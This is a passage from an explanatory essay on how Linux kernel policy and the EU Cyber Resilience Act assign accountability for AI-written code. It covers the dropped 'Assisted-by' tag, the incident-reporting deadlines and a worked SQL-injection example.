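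The instructions also recommend fixing a bug in the same session that found it, because the model's reasoning is still in its context and knowing why the code fails helps with the repair. Bun's reviewing agents worked without the author's reasoning, but their job was to notice what the author had missed.

### What maintainers argued first

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about a patch he had produced with a language model. The talk surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch, as Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. Several maintainers feared a flood of patches from people who didn't understand them. David Hildenbrand worried that such contributors would pass his questions on to the model. Other developers thought that a ban would be impossible to enforce and that people would use the tools in secret.

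Copyright was another concern, since a model might reproduce someone else's code. At a maintainers' summit in Tokyo that December, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, argued that the sign-off should cover the legal side, according to LWN's *Leading items* (2025). Steve Rostedt agreed that submitters are responsible for their code, but he wondered what would happen if a court ruled against a model years after maintainers had accepted its code. Ted Ts'o pointed out that developers can already submit code their employers own, and that this had almost never caused trouble.

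Corbet's objection is harder to answer. A person who submits code written by a model probably can't tell any better than the maintainer whether the model copied it. The sign-off establishes that the submitter is responsible, but doesn't give them the information they need to be sure.

The maintainers at the summit broadly agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, but they did not assume that people are better than AI tools at finding mistakes. Jens Axboe described giving three reviewers a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed condition. All three missed it, and an AI tool found it.

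### The disclosure tag that most people left out

The policy entered the kernel's documentation in February 2026 and originally asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. Levin had said he would not try to enforce this, and many contributors ignored it. In a July reply on the kernel mailing list, Corbet (2026) counted 706 commits with the tag in a test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He wanted the project to enforce the rule or drop it.

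Some developers also saw the tag as free advertising for AI companies, so the project shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM". According to Corbet's message about that change, at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying patches. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October the tag appeared on about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Kroah-Hartman had wanted to keep the tag as a signal for reviewers but came to support removing it. At a summit in Prague on 8 October, maintainers agreed to drop it, and the current policy no longer mentions it.

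Under the companion guidelines, contributors should still disclose which tools they used, for which parts, with what prompts, and how they tested the result. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the change. According to a summit report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical post on the blog LPAR, maintainers now want these disclosures in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

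Reviewers will see the disclosure in the cover letter, but it may not be in the history that developers search years later. LPAR objects that it will then be hard to tell whether a serious defect came from a model. This is a loss for commits that would have had the tag. But so many people leave the tag out that its absence was never good evidence that a person had written the code.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

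The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and hardware products on the EU market but exempts some that have their own safety laws, such as cars and medical devices. Under the act, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. Even a free product can be covered if the manufacturer supplies it as part of a business.

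The Act applies the same rules to code whether a person or a model wrote it, though it has separate rules for products that are high-risk AI systems. A company that has an agent write its software is still the manufacturer, just as if it had hired a contractor. The kernel policy bars AI agents from signing off and gives them special steps for bug reports, but it holds the submitter responsible for all code.

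The Act imposes no duties on people who contribute to open-source projects they aren't responsible for. A volunteer who signs off a kernel patch therefore doesn't become a manufacturer, but a company that sells a router running Linux does, and its duties extend to the kernel. The Act also creates a category called open-source software stewards for organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties and are exempt from the Act's fines.

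### What applies now and what starts in 2027

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available or, for severe incidents, within a month after the 72-hour notification.

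The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform that passes it to the relevant national response teams and to ENISA. Those teams can delay sharing the details in exceptional circumstances, under conditions set by a separate 2026 regulation. Stewards must also report, but only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger these deadlines. Models now find many flaws, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. If manufacturers had to report every flaw, they would have to send the authorities thousands of reports about flaws they had not yet had time to triage.

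Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of a product and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to test its security regularly, keep a list of its components and provide free security updates without delay. This support must normally last at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has developed, which could help projects that now receive many reports without patches.

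Long-term support will be difficult for some products built on Linux. The kernel project supports a version for six years at most, but power plants and railways may run one for decades. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a project for industrial Linux, maintains some versions for at least ten years and plans to help manufacturers meet the Act's requirements. LWN reports that the platform's kernel team reviews more than 1,000 patches a month for possible use in older versions.

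The reporting duty applies to products already on the market, but the wider duties will apply to products sold before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines appear to apply only from December 2027, because the article on fines isn't among the parts of the Act that took effect early.

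EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated version has the same date as the original publication, which suggests that the changes corrected the text rather than added duties. The European Commission has issued guidance that clarifies the reporting rules.

### One flaw under both rules

Suppose a company sells the online shop program to retailers in the EU. Its coding agent writes the surname search with the SQL injection flaw, a second model approves the change, and an employee merges it without reading it. At 9:00 on Monday 8 March 2027, the company gets reliable evidence that an attacker is using the flaw to copy customers' orders. If it releases a fix a week later, its timetable is:

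| Time | What the company does |
|---|---|
| By 9:00 on Tuesday 9 March | Sends the early warning |
| By 9:00 on Thursday 11 March | Sends the fuller notification, with an initial assessment |
| Monday 15 March | Releases the fix |
| By Monday 29 March | Sends the final report |

The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do to protect themselves. It can't pass these duties to the developer of either model. A contract might let it recover some of its costs from a supplier, but it still has to report on time. The retailers might also have claims against the company under other laws. If an agent reads the company's security inbox, the company needs to get evidence of an attack to a person quickly, because the 24 hours may start before anyone opens the agent's summary.

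If a retailer had written the same program only for its own website, its customers would be just as exposed, but the Act would probably not apply because the retailer would not be placing a product on the market.

Suppose an agent writes a kernel driver, the code that lets the kernel control a device. Another model approves it, and a developer signs it off and submits it without reading it. The developer has broken the kernel's rule, because the second model's approval doesn't replace their own review. Maintainers can ask the developer to explain the code and reject it if the developer can't.

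If reviewers miss the flaw and attackers exploit it in routers, the developer and the maintainers would be expected to help repair the kernel. The router's manufacturer has to meet the Act's deadlines and get the fix to its customers. A manufacturer that took the driver from the public kernel can't avoid these duties by pointing to the developer's signature.

A record of the review would help in both cases, though neither set of rules requires a log of which model wrote each line. The most useful record would show what the reviewers checked, the security tests they ran and their results, and who accepted the remaining risk. With the change's history and a list of released versions, the shop company could quickly work out which customers were affected. It could also search for other code that the agent wrote in the same way.

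The second model's approval would be weaker evidence, since it would show only that a review took place, not that it covered SQL injection. A security test that enters a surname containing an apostrophe would be better, because anyone could run it again. From December 2027, such records could also help the company show that it had assessed and tested the product properly, but it would still have to fix the flaw and report an attack.

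### Can one person answer for that much code?

One objection to these rules is that human approval means little when people approve more code than they can read. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Sumner did not read all million lines of his Bun port, so it would not have met the kernel's standard. A kernel developer with a change that size would have to spend months reviewing it, split the review with others, or sign off on code they hadn't read.

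The reply is that accountability limits what people submit. Someone who must explain and repair their patches has a reason not to send them in bulk. A maintainer can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, whereas a disclosure tag is easy to omit. But Hildenbrand's worry applies here too, because a contributor can get a plausible answer from a model. As models get better at explaining code, a good answer becomes weaker evidence that the contributor understands the patch.

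Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and opposes restrictions on AI tools, expects developers to understand their code whatever tools they use to write it. In October 2026 he posted under his own name a set of patches that Claude Code had written and reviewed under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Other developers reviewing the patches then found a serious fault he had missed, a race condition, which depends on the timing of operations. Torvalds handed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already worked on the same problem.

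No study has measured whether the sign-off rule reduces the number of poor patches. Corbet doubted in 2025 that it would, because maintainers had long received patches that their submitters didn't understand. At the Prague summit, Torvalds argued that the project should make it harder for new people to contribute, which may mean the rule had not kept the volume of patches manageable.

The Act depends less on the quality of any one approval, because the manufacturer has the same duties whether or not its reviewer read the code. A company that releases code faster than it can check it may have to pay for more repairs and reports later. This gives it a reason to reserve careful human review for the riskiest changes, as CodeRabbit's chief executive recommends doing for changes to payments and access rules. The incentive is weaker if the company is unlikely to notice an attack, since the reporting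 deadlines start only once it becomes aware of one.
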